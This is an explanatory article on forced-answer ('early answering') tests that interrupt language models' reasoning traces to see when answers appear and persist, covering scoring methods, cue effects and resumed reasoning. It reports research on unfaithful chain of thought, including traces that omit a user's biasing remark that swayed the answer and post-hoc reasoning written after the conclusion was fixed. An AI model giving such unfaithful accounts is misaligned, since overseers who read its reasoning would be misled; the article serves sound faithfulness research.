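# Forced-Answer Tests on Partial Reasoning Traces and Whether Early Answers Persist

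## What is a forced-answer test, and why was it devised?

A forced-answer test is an experiment on language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The experimenter stops the reasoning at a chosen point, tells the model to answer immediately, and records the answer. Repeating this at several points in the same reasoning shows roughly when an answer became available and whether the remaining reasoning changed it. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the test in 2023, under the name "early answering", to find out how much a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes first.

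Current work applies the test to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in text before answering. This text is called a *reasoning trace*, better known as a chain of thought. Ordinary chat models also write traces if the prompt asks them to think step by step. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a research post on models that keep reasoning after they have settled on an answer, points out that reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well, has led to longer and more elaborate traces. A model's *original final answer* is the one it gives when it first finishes a trace without interruption.

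### One problem, three cuts

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes a four-sentence reasoning trace for a word problem about an invented people. In the problem, 30% of the population own at least one television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The task is to find the percentage of the whole population with at least four, and the five options include 24% and the correct answer, 7.2%. The trace restates the 30%, gives 24% as the share of that group with four or more, multiplies the two figures to get 7.2%, and names the matching option.

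An experimenter could cut this trace after any sentence. The part before the cut is a *prefix*, and the answer the model gives after seeing only the prefix is a *forced answer*. The first sentence adds nothing to the question, so a model that answers 7.2% at this point has either multiplied without writing anything down or guessed correctly. The second sentence gives both figures together but not their product. The third contains 7.2%, so the model only has to find the matching letter.

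Suppose the three forced answers were 24%, 7.2% and 7.2%. This sequence is an *answer trajectory*. It shows that the experimenter could elicit the original final answer, 7.2%, after two sentences, and that this answer showed *persistence*, meaning that every longer prefix tested produced it again. It does not show that the written multiplication played no part when the model ran uninterrupted, because the model might have used that sentence even if it could have done without it. The test supports the claim that the answer was available early much more directly than the claim that the later reasoning did nothing, though people easily infer the second from the first.

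### Faithfulness and post-hoc reasoning

The concern behind the test predates reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities that researchers tended to conflate. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately represents the process that led to the model's prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. They also argued that researchers should not use human ratings to measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to rate its explanations would not need the explanations.

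A reasoning trace is faithful if it does not misrepresent the model's real reasoning and does not omit anything that was causally important for the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes both requirements in a prompt for the model. A trace can fail either requirement and still read well. In a post on its tests of reasoning models, Anthropic says there is no specific reason why a reported chain of thought must reflect the true process.

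In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) showed that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. They added a remark to multiple-choice questions in which the user says he thinks a certain option, always a wrong one, is correct but would like to hear the model's view. The remark lowered the model's accuracy by 21.3 percentage points when it reasoned in writing, compared with 16.6 points when it answered directly after a few worked examples. The researchers never saw a trace mention the remark, so a reader could not have learned from the traces why the model favored the wrong option.

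Forced-answer tests are meant to detect a different fault, *post-hoc reasoning*, which is reasoning written after the conclusion was already fixed. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to produce it for study, using training prompts that state the correct answer and ask for plausible reasoning towards it, so the model doesn't have to work the answer out. In normal use the model isn't given the answer, and an observer cannot tell from the text whether it had one before it began to write. The order of the text doesn't show this either, because the trace always comes before the stated answer.

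### The early-answering experiment

Radhakrishnan and colleagues explain why this matters for safety. As models take on harder tasks, people find it harder to check the results. Reading the model's reasoning may let them check the process instead, but only if that reasoning is faithful. Nobody has an independent record of a model's real reasoning to compare with the trace, which is the first limitation Lanham and colleagues list. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers rely on proxies that make different assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

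Lanham and colleagues therefore looked for particular ways a trace could be unfaithful and built a test for each. The test for post-hoc reasoning assumes that if the conclusion was fixed early, deleting the later sentences should not change the answer.

They used a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), tuned with human feedback to act as a helpful assistant. They chose eight sets of multiple-choice questions on which they expected explicit reasoning to help. For each question they sampled 100 traces, with enough randomness that the traces differed. After each trace they added a request for the single most likely answer, wrote the start of the model's reply up to an open bracket, and recorded the probability the model gave to each option letter as the next token (a word or piece of a word).

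A program then split each trace into sentences, and the researchers asked the model the question again with no reasoning, with the first sentence, with the first two, and so on up to the whole trace. At each cut, the model answered without writing any new reasoning. The researchers compared each forced answer with the *complete-trace forced answer*, which the model gave to the same request after the whole trace. The *match rate* is the share of forced answers at a given cut that agree with this reference answer. It is always 100% at the full trace, where the reference answer is compared with itself.

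### The area over the match curve

The match rate, plotted against the percentage of the trace supplied, generally rises. Lanham and colleagues summarized the curve by the area above it. If *m*(*f*) is the match rate when the model receives a fraction *f* of the trace, the score is the integral of 1 − *m*(*f*) from *f* = 0 to *f* = 1. They calculated this score separately for each trace length, then averaged the scores, weighting each length by how common it was. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who ran the same test in their companion paper, approximated the area with a trapezoidal sum.

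In an invented example, four-sentence traces have match rates of 40%, 40%, 60%, 90% and 100% after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. The shortfalls are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The trapezoidal rule counts the two end values at half weight, which gives 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.4, and multiplying by the spacing of 0.25 gives a score of 0.35. A score of zero would mean that the model gave its full-trace answer at every cut, including the one with no reasoning. Higher scores mean that the model needed more of the trace to reach that answer, which Lanham and colleagues interpret as less post-hoc reasoning.

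Their results ran from 0.44 down to 0.02:

| Task | Type of question | Area over the curve | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28 | 43 | +15.32 |
| LogiQA | Logic, from a Chinese civil-service exam | 0.26 | 42 | 43 | +1.02 |
| MMLU | Exam questions across 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68 | 71 | +3.77 |
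| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71 | 66 | −4.69 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59 | 63 | +4.38 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82 | 84 | +2.71 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 88 | 90 | +2.28 |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 0.02 | 96 | 96 | +0.77 |

On AQuA, the full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and the match rate stayed low until the last two sentences. On OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets, the full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. Although the model and prompting method were the same, the answers seem to have depended on the written reasoning for algebra but mostly not for school science.

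Lanham and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model almost always states its answer in the last steps of the trace. Part of the rise at the end of any match curve, including the late jump on AQuA, therefore comes from the model copying an answer already stated in the trace.

### What the score tracked

Lanham and colleagues found little correlation between a task's score and how much reasoning improved its accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest score, although reasoning added only about one point of accuracy. HellaSwag lost accuracy and still scored higher than four tasks that gained. This can happen because the score counts a change from a right answer to a wrong one just as much as the reverse, while accuracy reflects only the net effect, and over thousands of traces the two kinds of change can nearly cancel out. The finding of little correlation depends on how one treats AQuA,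 though. The ordinary correlation coefficient over the eight tasks in the table is about 0.7, but it falls to about −0.1 without AQuA. Eight tasks, one of them an extreme case, are too few to establish whether the score and the accuracy gain are correlated.

The score is clearly connected to how well the model could do without reasoning. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace. Two sets of answers that are each wrong about 4% of the time can disagree in at most about 8% of cases, so these accuracies alone nearly guaranteed the figure of under 10%. A low score on an easy task means that the model did not need the reasoning. It does not settle whether the reasoning is a false account, and Lanham and colleagues themselves say that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful.

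They supported the result with another test, in which they put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed. This test ranked the tasks in almost the same order, from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on ARC Easy. The agreement makes it less likely that the early-answering scores come only from the strangeness of cut-off text. But a model that already knows the answer can keep it in both tests, so the agreement doesn't show whether the model ignored its reasoning or already knew the answer.

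Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, pursued this point using a simpler measure from Lanham and colleagues' paper, which compares only the answer a model gives with no reasoning and the answer it gives with all of it. Lanham and colleagues had used the measure to compare model sizes and found that on seven of the eight tasks a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion one. Bentham and colleagues tried it on three families of open models and found that weak models often gave the same answer both times because they favoured a certain letter. To correct for this, they divided the agreement rate by how often a model picked the same letter after the options were shuffled. The corrected measure followed accuracy closely, with an R² of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect straight-line fit), against 0.025 before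 the correction. They concluded that the measure may provide little information about faithfulness. Their experiment did not include the intermediate cuts, so it does not discredit the full match curve, but that curve starts with the no-reasoning comparison they examined.

### Why the 2023 numbers do not describe current systems

The traces in the 2023 experiment averaged four sentences, and 89% had three to six. The chat assistant that wrote them was prompted to do so and had no training for long reasoning. By comparison, the reasoning models in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) averaged about 2,391 tokens per problem.

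There is also some evidence that reasoning models settle on answers differently from ordinary instruction-tuned models. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used an *activation probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a model's answer from its internal activations, before the model had written any reasoning. The probe did considerably worse on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI, than on instruction-tuned models on every dataset but one. Pushing the activations in the direction the probe had identified flipped the other models' answers but hardly ever flipped GPT-OSS's. The paper's hypothesis is that a reasoning model mostly works out its answer within the trace. The evidence comes from a single reasoning model, and a probe can miss information that is present in the activations, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that a figure like "under 10%" applies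 to newer systems.

Later papers use almost the same procedure. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), the paper behind Goodfire's post, uses both "forced answering" and "early answering" for the method and cites Lanham and colleagues for it. *Drop the Act* (2026) writes the method as a function of a question and a prefix. The function appends an instruction to stop and answer, and the model then produces its answer by taking the most probable token at each step.

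## How is the test run on a reasoning model, and what do its scores measure?

A reasoning model writes its trace in a separate section of its output, marked at the start and end. To get an answer, the experimenter has to close this section, a step the 2023 version of the test did not need. The other steps are much the same, but researchers now carry them out in different ways, which affects what the scores mean.

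### From a saved trace to a series of forced answers

The experimenter first lets the model answer normally, saves the trace, and cuts every prefix from it. If the model wrote a new trace for each cut, two forced answers might differ because the traces differed, not because one prefix was longer.

Results also depend on which traces the experimenter keeps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) compared three successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on addition problems. Dalton kept only traces that ended on their own, with a readable final answer and clear boundaries. Of the 124 initial problems, 77 had such a trace from all three versions. The results therefore do not cover traces that never stopped, which the last version sometimes produced even with a very large token budget.

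Researchers must also choose where to cut the trace. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut after every sentence. *Reasoning Theater* cuts between paragraphs, and Dalton cut after headings, sentences and single arithmetic steps. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, divided each trace into tenths by token count. Their method needs only eleven queries per trace, including one with no reasoning and one with all of it, and it puts long and short traces on the same scale. However, it can cut in the middle of a thought. In one of their examples, the 10% prefix ends after the first digit of a planet's density, 5.5. Cutting after sentences avoids most such breaks, but a trace of 200 sentences then needs 201 queries.

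The experimenter then closes the reasoning section. For Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, this means adding the marker that ends the thinking. GPT-OSS uses named channels, so the experimenter closes the analysis channel and opens the one for the final reply. With Qwen3, Ballon and colleagues also add a sentence before the marker, written as if by the model, saying that the user is short of time and the model must answer now. For the no-reasoning baseline, the experimenter closes the reasoning section while it is still empty.

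Most researchers also add an answer cue, which is the opening of the reply they want. Datta and colleagues first told the model to give its answer in a fixed format. After closing the reasoning, they wrote the start of that format, stopping where the option letter belongs so that the next token would be a letter. They did the same for numerical answers, but this limited them to questions whose correct answer is a single token. For DeepSeek-R1, *Reasoning Theater* uses a similar opening, which its researchers chose because it most often produced a letter immediately. The wording of a cue can influence the answer.

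### Reading the answer

To obtain the answer, experimenters commonly sample it according to the model's probabilities, take the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding), or record the probabilities of all the options. Suppose the model gives C a probability of 51% and B 49%. Greedy decoding returns C every time, but a tiny shift in the probabilities at the next cut could change the answer to B. Sampling returns B almost half the time, so the answer can change between cuts even if the probabilities don't. Recording both probabilities shows that the model was nearly undecided, but this method is simple only when each possible answer is a single token.

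Ballon and colleagues recorded the probability of every option letter and took the most probable one as the forced answer. Datta and colleagues also used the most probable letter for multiple-choice questions but sampled longer answers, such as the search query a model would send to a search tool. Dalton used greedy decoding and allowed up to 16 tokens at intermediate cuts, since a sum can have several digits.

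Finally, a program extracts the answer and compares it with a reference, which can introduce errors. A comparison restricted to option letters always produces an answer, even if the model was about to write something else. Ballon and colleagues therefore also measured how much probability went to other tokens. This helped them explain why the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell over the last 10% of the trace. In 27% of its traces, the model had used a typesetting command that draws a box around an answer, which pushed the forced answer towards option A. The drop had little to do with the quality of the reasoning, and a test that made its last cut at 90% of the trace would have missed it.

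In longer replies, the model may go back to calculating instead of answering. Dalton excluded such replies at intermediate cuts. This keeps new reasoning from counting as an immediate answer, but it leaves gaps in the trajectory. If the model answers correctly at one cut, resumes calculating at the next, and answers correctly at the one after that, Dalton's scoring treats the correct answers as unbroken.

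Datta and colleagues converted each search query to a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted two differently worded queries as the same answer if the cosine similarity of their vectors was at least 0.9. This rule is reasonable for comparing two queries but less so for a long series. Each query can be close enough to the one before it to count as the same answer, so the answer may drift far from the first query without a recorded change.

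The length or style of the added text, rather than its content, could also change the forced answer. Ballon and colleagues checked this by replacing prefixes with other material of the same length. Real traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 percentage points over the no-reasoning baseline, depending on the model and question set. With random tokens, the change ranged from −3.9 to +4.2 points, and with a trace written for another question, from −18.4 to +3.0. The real trace with its tokens shuffled still added 0.3 to 10.8 points, so some of the benefit comes from the words alone, but most depends on a coherent argument about the question. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the usual rise in accuracy.

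### The reference answer decides the question

The meaning of a match rate depends on which answer the experimenter compares the forced answers with. Researchers use the original final answer, the correct answer or the forced answer after the complete trace, and these can all differ. Suppose the correct option is A, the model originally answered C, and its forced answer after the complete trace is B. If the experimenter stops the model halfway and it answers C, it can already give its original final answer. If it answers B, the second half of the trace made no difference to the forced answer. If it answers A, it was right halfway through but would have gone wrong later.

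*Reasoning Theater* compares forced answers with the model's original final answer, because it studies how early the model's own conclusion becomes available. The model wrote the original answer after finishing by itself and the forced answer after an interruption and a cue, so the match rate can stay below 100% even when the model receives its entire trace.

The 2023 experiment avoids this difference by using the forced answer at the complete trace as its reference, since that answer is obtained in the same way as the others. Comparing against it shows whether the missing text changes the model's response to the interruption, but not whether the model would have given the same response uninterrupted. The match at the full trace is guaranteed to be 100%, so it provides no evidence about what the model would have said uninterrupted.

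Comparing forced answers with the correct answers measures accuracy, which matters to someone who wants to stop a model early to save computing time. Accuracy can differ widely from agreement, which compares forced answers with the model's answer after the complete trace. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the models that Ballon and colleagues tested were right on 49.0% to 73.1% of questions after the complete trace. Agreement at that point would be 100%, because the answers would be compared with themselves. On 7% to 11% of the questions, the forced answer was correct with no reasoning and wrong with the complete trace. The early answer to such a question counts as a success for accuracy but as a mismatch for agreement.

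Some papers use "final" in terms that refer to forced answers, not to the original final answer. Ballon and colleagues use "final response" for the forced answer at 100% of the trace, and the "final answer switch" in the paper by Datta and colleagues is the last change within a series of forced answers. In some experiments, Dalton gave one model's prefix to another model, as did Ballon and colleagues. The original final answer then belongs to the model that wrote the trace, not to the one that is answering.

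### Scores for a single trajectory

Even with a clear reference, a match rate can hide changes within individual traces. If half the traces move from B to C between two cuts and the other half move from C to B, the match rate for C is 50% at both cuts, although every answer changed. The area over the match curve has the same weakness because it is an average of these rates. To find out whether answers persist, researchers have to track each trace's answers from cut to cut.

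Let *A*(0) be the forced answer with no reasoning, *A*(*i*) the forced answer after step *i*, and *A*(*n*) the forced answer after the whole trace. Let *r* be the reference answer. The last column of the table gives the scores for an invented example in which the forced answers from step 0 to step 6 are B, C, C, B, C, C, C, and the reference is the original final answer, C.

| Score | Definition | Value |
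|---|---|---|
| First match | The smallest *i* for which *A*(*i*) = *r* | 1 |
| Number of switches | The number of steps *i* from 0 to *n* − 1 for which *A*(*i*) ≠ *A*(*i* + 1) | 3 |
| Last switch, *t*\* | The largest *i* for which *A*(*i*) ≠ *A*(*i* + 1), or −1 if there is none | 3 |
| Stable point | The smallest *i* for which *A*(*j*) = *r* at every tested step *j* ≥ *i* | 4 |

Datta and colleagues defined the number of switches and the last switch. They number a switch by the step before the change, so a last switch at 3 means the new answer appears at step 4. Dalton defined the stable point, using the correct answer as the reference.

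In the example, the model first answers C at step 1, but the answer is not stable until step 4 because the model returns to B at step 3. The first match shows only that the experimenter could elicit C once, and a match becomes more likely as the number of cuts grows. A model that guessed independently among four options at each cut would match the reference at least once in five cuts about 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). The stable point measures when the answer begins to persist, and it is much harder to reach by luck because every later answer must also agree.

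The result also depends on which answer is used as the reference. If the correct answer to the example question were B, the trajectory would first match it at step 0 but would have no stable point, because it ends on C. Dalton would classify this trajectory as uncommitted. Datta and colleagues, who judge stability by the trajectory's own last answer, would say that it settled at step 4. Both descriptions are accurate, because Dalton checks whether the trajectory settles on the correct answer, while Datta and colleagues check whether it settles on any answer. When the last forced answer equals the reference, the stable point is always *t*\* + 1.

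Datta and colleagues use the last switch to calculate how many tokens the model wrote after its forced answer stopped changing. If each step in the example contains 100 tokens, the trace has 600 tokens, and 200 of them come after step 4. The calculation only works in hindsight, because an observer at step 2, who has just seen the model give C twice in a row, cannot know that it will return to B.

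### Smoothing out brief changes

Long traces often contain short lapses like the one at step 3. Datta and colleagues call these transient answer flips and count cases where the model leaves an answer and returns to it after at most *k* steps, with *k* = 3 as the default. Their formula counts two in the example: the single B at step 3, which lies between runs of C, and the run of C at steps 1 and 2, which lies between two Bs. The second is included because the formula does not distinguish a lapse from an early sign of the eventual answer. The count also stops before the end of the trace, so with *k* = 3 it leaves out a one-step lapse just before the last forced answer.

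They regard most of these brief changes as noise and remove them with *hold-for-k smoothing*, which accepts a new answer only after the model has given it at *k* consecutive steps. If *H*(*i*) is the smoothed answer at step *i*, the rule is:

- *H*(*i*) = *A*(*i*) if *A*(*i*), *A*(*i* − 1), …, *A*(*i* − *k* + 1) are all the same;
- *H*(*i*) = *H*(*i* − 1) otherwise.

The published formula does not fix a starting value, so the example below takes *H*(0) = *A*(0) and sets *k* to 2.

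| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | B | C | C | B | C | C | C |
| Smoothed answer | B | B | C | C | C | C | C |

The smoothed series switches to C at step 2 and stays there, because B at step 3 does not last long enough to replace it. Smoothing therefore reduces the number of switches from three to one and moves the stable point from step 4 to step 2. With 100 tokens per step, the reasoning after the last switch doubles from 200 tokens to 400. But a model stopped at step 3 would still answer B, because smoothing changes only the experimenter's record. A smoothed trajectory is therefore weak evidence for persistence in the strict sense.

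Smoothing is still useful for a program that decides when to stop a model, because the hold-for-*k* rule needs only the answers so far and can filter out a flip caused by an awkward cut. But it also delays the recognition of real changes. If the model answers B until the last step and then switches to C, smoothing with *k* = 2 keeps B and records no switch. This is a serious limitation for traces in which the conclusion appears only in the last sentence. On multiple-choice questions, smoothing raised the share of Qwen3-4B's trajectories with no switch from 58.6% to 67.0%, so such a figure quoted from Datta and colleagues is ambiguous unless it is labeled as smoothed or unsmoothed.

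### What sparse cuts miss

Testing fewer cuts can also hide the lapse, even without smoothing. Testing the example only at steps 0, 2, 4 and 6 gives B, C, C, C, so C appears stable from step 2. Testing only at steps 0, 3 and 6 gives B, B, C, so C seems to appear only at the end. In general, dropping cuts can reduce but never increase the number of observed switches, can delay but never advance the first match, and can move the stable point in either direction.

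Ballon and colleagues report a flip rate, the share of questions on which the most probable option changed since the previous tenth of the trace. They acknowledge that equal slices may hide differences in how much information each part of a trace contains. In a trace of 5,000 tokens, neighbouring cuts are 500 tokens apart, enough for a model to give up an option and come back to it. Cutting at the end of each sentence narrows the gap, but the answers within a sentence are still not observed. Anyone who claims that an answer persisted should therefore state how far apart the cuts were.

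### Access to closed models

To run the test, the experimenter must be able to read the raw trace and put a shortened copy back into the model's reasoning section, followed by the closing marker. Some scores also require the model's token probabilities. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow all of this. A hosting company's interface may offer enough access for part of the work. *Reasoning Theater*, for example, generated traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B through OpenRouter, an online service that gives access to models run by other companies. The paper used an option letter's probability only when that letter was among the 20 most likely next tokens, so a very unlikely option could be missing from the record.

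A closed model's interface may not meet these conditions. If the developer releases only a summary of the trace, the experimenter has no prefix of the actual reasoning to use. If the interface accepts text only as a user's message, the experimenter can paste in a partial trace and ask for an answer, but the model then processes the trace as user input instead of continuing its own reasoning. This is a different experiment from a forced-answer test, and its results may differ. Access depends on the provider's current interface, so experimenters have to check each model.

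Datta and colleagues, Ballon and colleagues, Dalton and *Reasoning Theater* all applied the test to open-weight models only. Ballon and colleagues caution that closed frontier models may reason by different mechanisms. Developers could run the test on their own closed models, but outsiders would need the developer to give them the raw trace and control over the prefix.

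## Why can a fresh forced answer differ from the model's original final answer?

To get a forced answer, the experimenter alters the context and samples the model again, so the new answer can differ from the original final answer even if the removed reasoning had no effect.

### How often two draws should match

Take one saved trace. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the model gives answer *a* in the original context, and *q*(*a*) the probability that it gives *a* when forced. If the two draws are independent, the chance that both are *a* is *p*(*a*)*q*(*a*). Two draws cannot match on more than one answer at once, so the chance of any match is the sum over all possible answers:

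P(match) = Σ *p*(*a*) *q*(*a*)

Suppose the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, whether or not its reasoning is interrupted. The expected match rate between the forced and original answers is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The other 18% of forced answers differ from the original because of random sampling, not because of the missing reasoning.

If the experimenter uses greedy decoding for the forced answer, the model always gives the answer that has a 90% probability. This matches the original answer 90% of the time, because the original was sampled. If the experimenter used greedy decoding for both answers, the match rate would be 100%.

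A higher match rate does not mean the two contexts are more alike. If the cue raised the probability of the favoured answer from 90% to 100%, the match rate with sampling would rise from 82% to 90%, even though the cue had changed the model's behavior.

Because the trace is fixed, *p* covers only the randomness that remains after the model has written it. If the trace ends by stating an answer, *p* is probably close to 100% for that answer, so sampling should cause few mismatches. After a short prefix, though, sampling the forced answer can cause many mismatches. For example, if *q* gives four options 25% each, the match rate is 25% whatever *p* is.

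### Mismatches after a complete trace

Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, measured how often the forced answer differs from the original when no reasoning is missing. TrAC is a method for estimating whether a model's answer is correct without access to the right answer. It takes a completed trace, adds the end-of-thinking marker and a cue that begins "The final answer is", and lets the model write at most 16 more tokens by greedy decoding. A program then checks whether the new answer is equivalent to the original.

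Across six reasoning models and five sets of mathematics problems, the fresh forced answer matched the original final answer for 87.6% of the traces that had led to a correct answer, but for only 24.7% of those that had led to an incorrect one.

Yu and colleagues normally sampled the original response at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature sets how much randomness the sampling allows). To find out whether this randomness caused the mismatches, they varied the decoding on Qwen3-8B:

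| Original response | Forced answer | Match rate on MATH500 (%) | Match rate on Minerva (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | Greedy | 75.3 | 67.4 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 77.1 | 65.4 |
| Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.7 | 75.9 | 67.4 |
| Temperature 0.2 | Greedy | 76.1 | 63.4 |
| Temperature 1.0 | Greedy | 75.9 | 65.2 |

When the original and forced answers were both generated with greedy decoding, which involves no sampling, they still differed on about 23% of the MATH500 problems and 35% of the Minerva problems. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something other than sampling, such as the changed context, the token limit or the way the answers were compared.

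The match rate for incorrect traces is not always low. On Minerva, in the default setting, Qwen3-8B solved 30.7% of the problems and matched its original answer on 67.4%. Even if every correct answer matched, at least 53% of the incorrect ones must have matched. Overall, though, mismatches were much more common when the model was wrong, so keeping only correctly solved problems will probably raise the reported match rate.

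The two answers sometimes differ because the original one is wrong. Yu and colleagues give an invented example in which a trace solves 3(*x* − 2) = 24 and correctly derives *x* = 10, but the model then returns 8, a number from an intermediate step. The forced answer is 10. The mismatch comes from a copying error in the original response, and the forced answer represents the reasoning better.

A forced answer also skips the explanation that a model normally writes between closing its reasoning and stating its answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026, *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*) measured this answer section in uninterrupted runs of four reasoning models and found that it averaged 547 to 822 tokens, depending on the model. A model can correct a mistake or make a new one in that text, so even an answer forced after the complete trace may lack text that influenced the original answer.

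### The wording and format of the cue

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested how much the cue matters by adding two cues to identical prefixes. One was their own request for a boxed answer, and the other came from CertaIndex, a method that stops a model once several forced answers in a row agree. They used two reasoning models and three sets of competition mathematics problems, saved each trace before adding any cue, and allowed 32 tokens per answer. The comparison covered 46,360 positions in 652 traces.

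The two cues produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Over all positions, however, their accuracy differed by only 0.9 percentage points, so neither cue was simply defective. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed the disagreement, because two different wrong answers count the same.

Mo and colleagues argue that an early forced answer is often a placeholder, produced because the cue requires an answer. If the model had settled on a wrong value, both cues should usually have elicited it. This reading is reasonable, but the wording need not account for the whole 54%. A model that is undecided among many values may also give different answers to the same cue if its answers are sampled. With ten equally likely answers, two samples match only 10% of the time. Isolating the effect of wording would require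 knowing how often repeated samples with the same cue differ. Whichever cause is larger, one early forced answer is poor evidence of how the model would have answered a slightly different request.

A cue can also elicit the wrong kind of answer. One problem, which has no answer options, asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. Every forced answer from token 384 to token 1,600, a span covering more than two thirds of the trace, was the letter D. The correct answer, 1/8, appeared only at the last cut. The letter probably reflects the model's familiarity with multiple-choice questions more than any answer it had reached by that point.

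In an exploratory run with a 7-billion-parameter model, Mo and colleagues collected 134 cases in which successive forced answers were the same and wrong. Two annotators labeled every case, and 18.7% were classified as answer-format errors in the final labels. Because the sample contains only repeated wrong answers, this figure does not show how common format errors are among all forced answers.

A forced answer can also differ because a token limit cuts it short. Two tokens are enough for an option letter, but a formula in typesetting code can take dozens. If the correct reply is 3*x*² + 2*x* + 1 and the limit cuts it off after 2*x*, a program may record 3*x*² + 2*x* as a changed answer. Koh and colleagues therefore limited intermediate answers to 2 tokens for multiple-choice science questions and 30 for competition mathematics.

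### A missing conclusion

Yu and colleagues found that about 78% of reasoning traces already contained the final answer. When the model is given one of these traces in full, it can copy the answer. If the trace is cut before the answer appears, the model has to derive the answer from the earlier steps and may fail.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tests the final line of the trace separately from the rest, using questions that require facts from several passages. When the model received only the final line, its exact-match score, which counts answers identical to the reference, stayed within 2.0 points of its score with the full trace. When it received everything except the final line, the score fell by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

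Losing a conclusion does not always change the answer, though. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) took worked solutions to grade-school math problems, removed the sentence that stated the answer, and gave the rest to models. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, still got 96% of 300 problems right, presumably because the remaining steps already contained the result.

Garcia then kept the correct steps but ended the solutions with a wrong answer. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost never answered correctly. Larger models followed the wrong answer less often. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so about 1% of the time.

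Reasoning models often propose an answer, check it and reject it. If the trace is cut just after the proposal, a small model may repeat that answer merely because it was the last one stated. A mismatch with the original final answer would then depend on where the trace was cut. Garcia's experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because it used finished solutions from a dataset, not interrupted traces in which the model was still considering possible answers.

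### Reasoning that resumes after the stop

A model sometimes keeps reasoning after its reasoning section is closed. Koh and colleagues inserted the end-of-thinking marker partway through traces and let the models write their answer sections freely. They counted how often a model produced a second end-of-thinking marker, a sign that it had gone back to reasoning.

Two existing methods chose most of the stopping points. DEER stops a model when it is sufficiently confident in a trial answer, and DynaSoR stops it when three trial answers in a row agree. Both also close the reasoning if it reaches a preset length. The table shows the share of all runs with a second marker, averaged over five sets of questions:

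| Model | With DEER (%) | With DynaSoR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9 | 22.8 |

A second marker never appeared when a model ended its own reasoning. On competition mathematics with DEER, R1-Distill-14B rarely produced a second marker when less than a fifth of its reasoning was cut, but it produced one in about 40% of runs when at least nine tenths was cut. Short prefixes are therefore the most likely to lead to a second marker, and any claim about an early answer depends on them.

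The text before the second marker looked like ordinary reasoning. It often contained "Wait", a word these models use when they reconsider, while the text after the marker rarely did. The text before the marker also tended to be longer when the interruption had removed more reasoning, with a correlation of 0.67 across 168 runs of R1-Distill-14B.

The no-reasoning baseline can have the same problem. When Koh and colleagues gave QwQ-32B an empty, closed reasoning section, it produced another end-of-thinking marker in 60.3% of runs. Its answer sections averaged 4,794 tokens, and its accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 83.1% when it reasoned normally. In many runs the model had reasoned in the answer section instead, so the similar accuracies don't show that it hardly needed to reason.

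Resumed reasoning appears to affect answers. Koh and colleagues adjusted R1-Distill-14B's attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier tokens, to give the inserted marker more weight. On 99 mathematics problems where the model had resumed its reasoning, this suppressed most of the resumption, and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so at least 12 answers changed from right to wrong. The adjustment probably didn't cause this fall by damaging the model in general, because accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.5% on the 401 problems where the model had not resumed.

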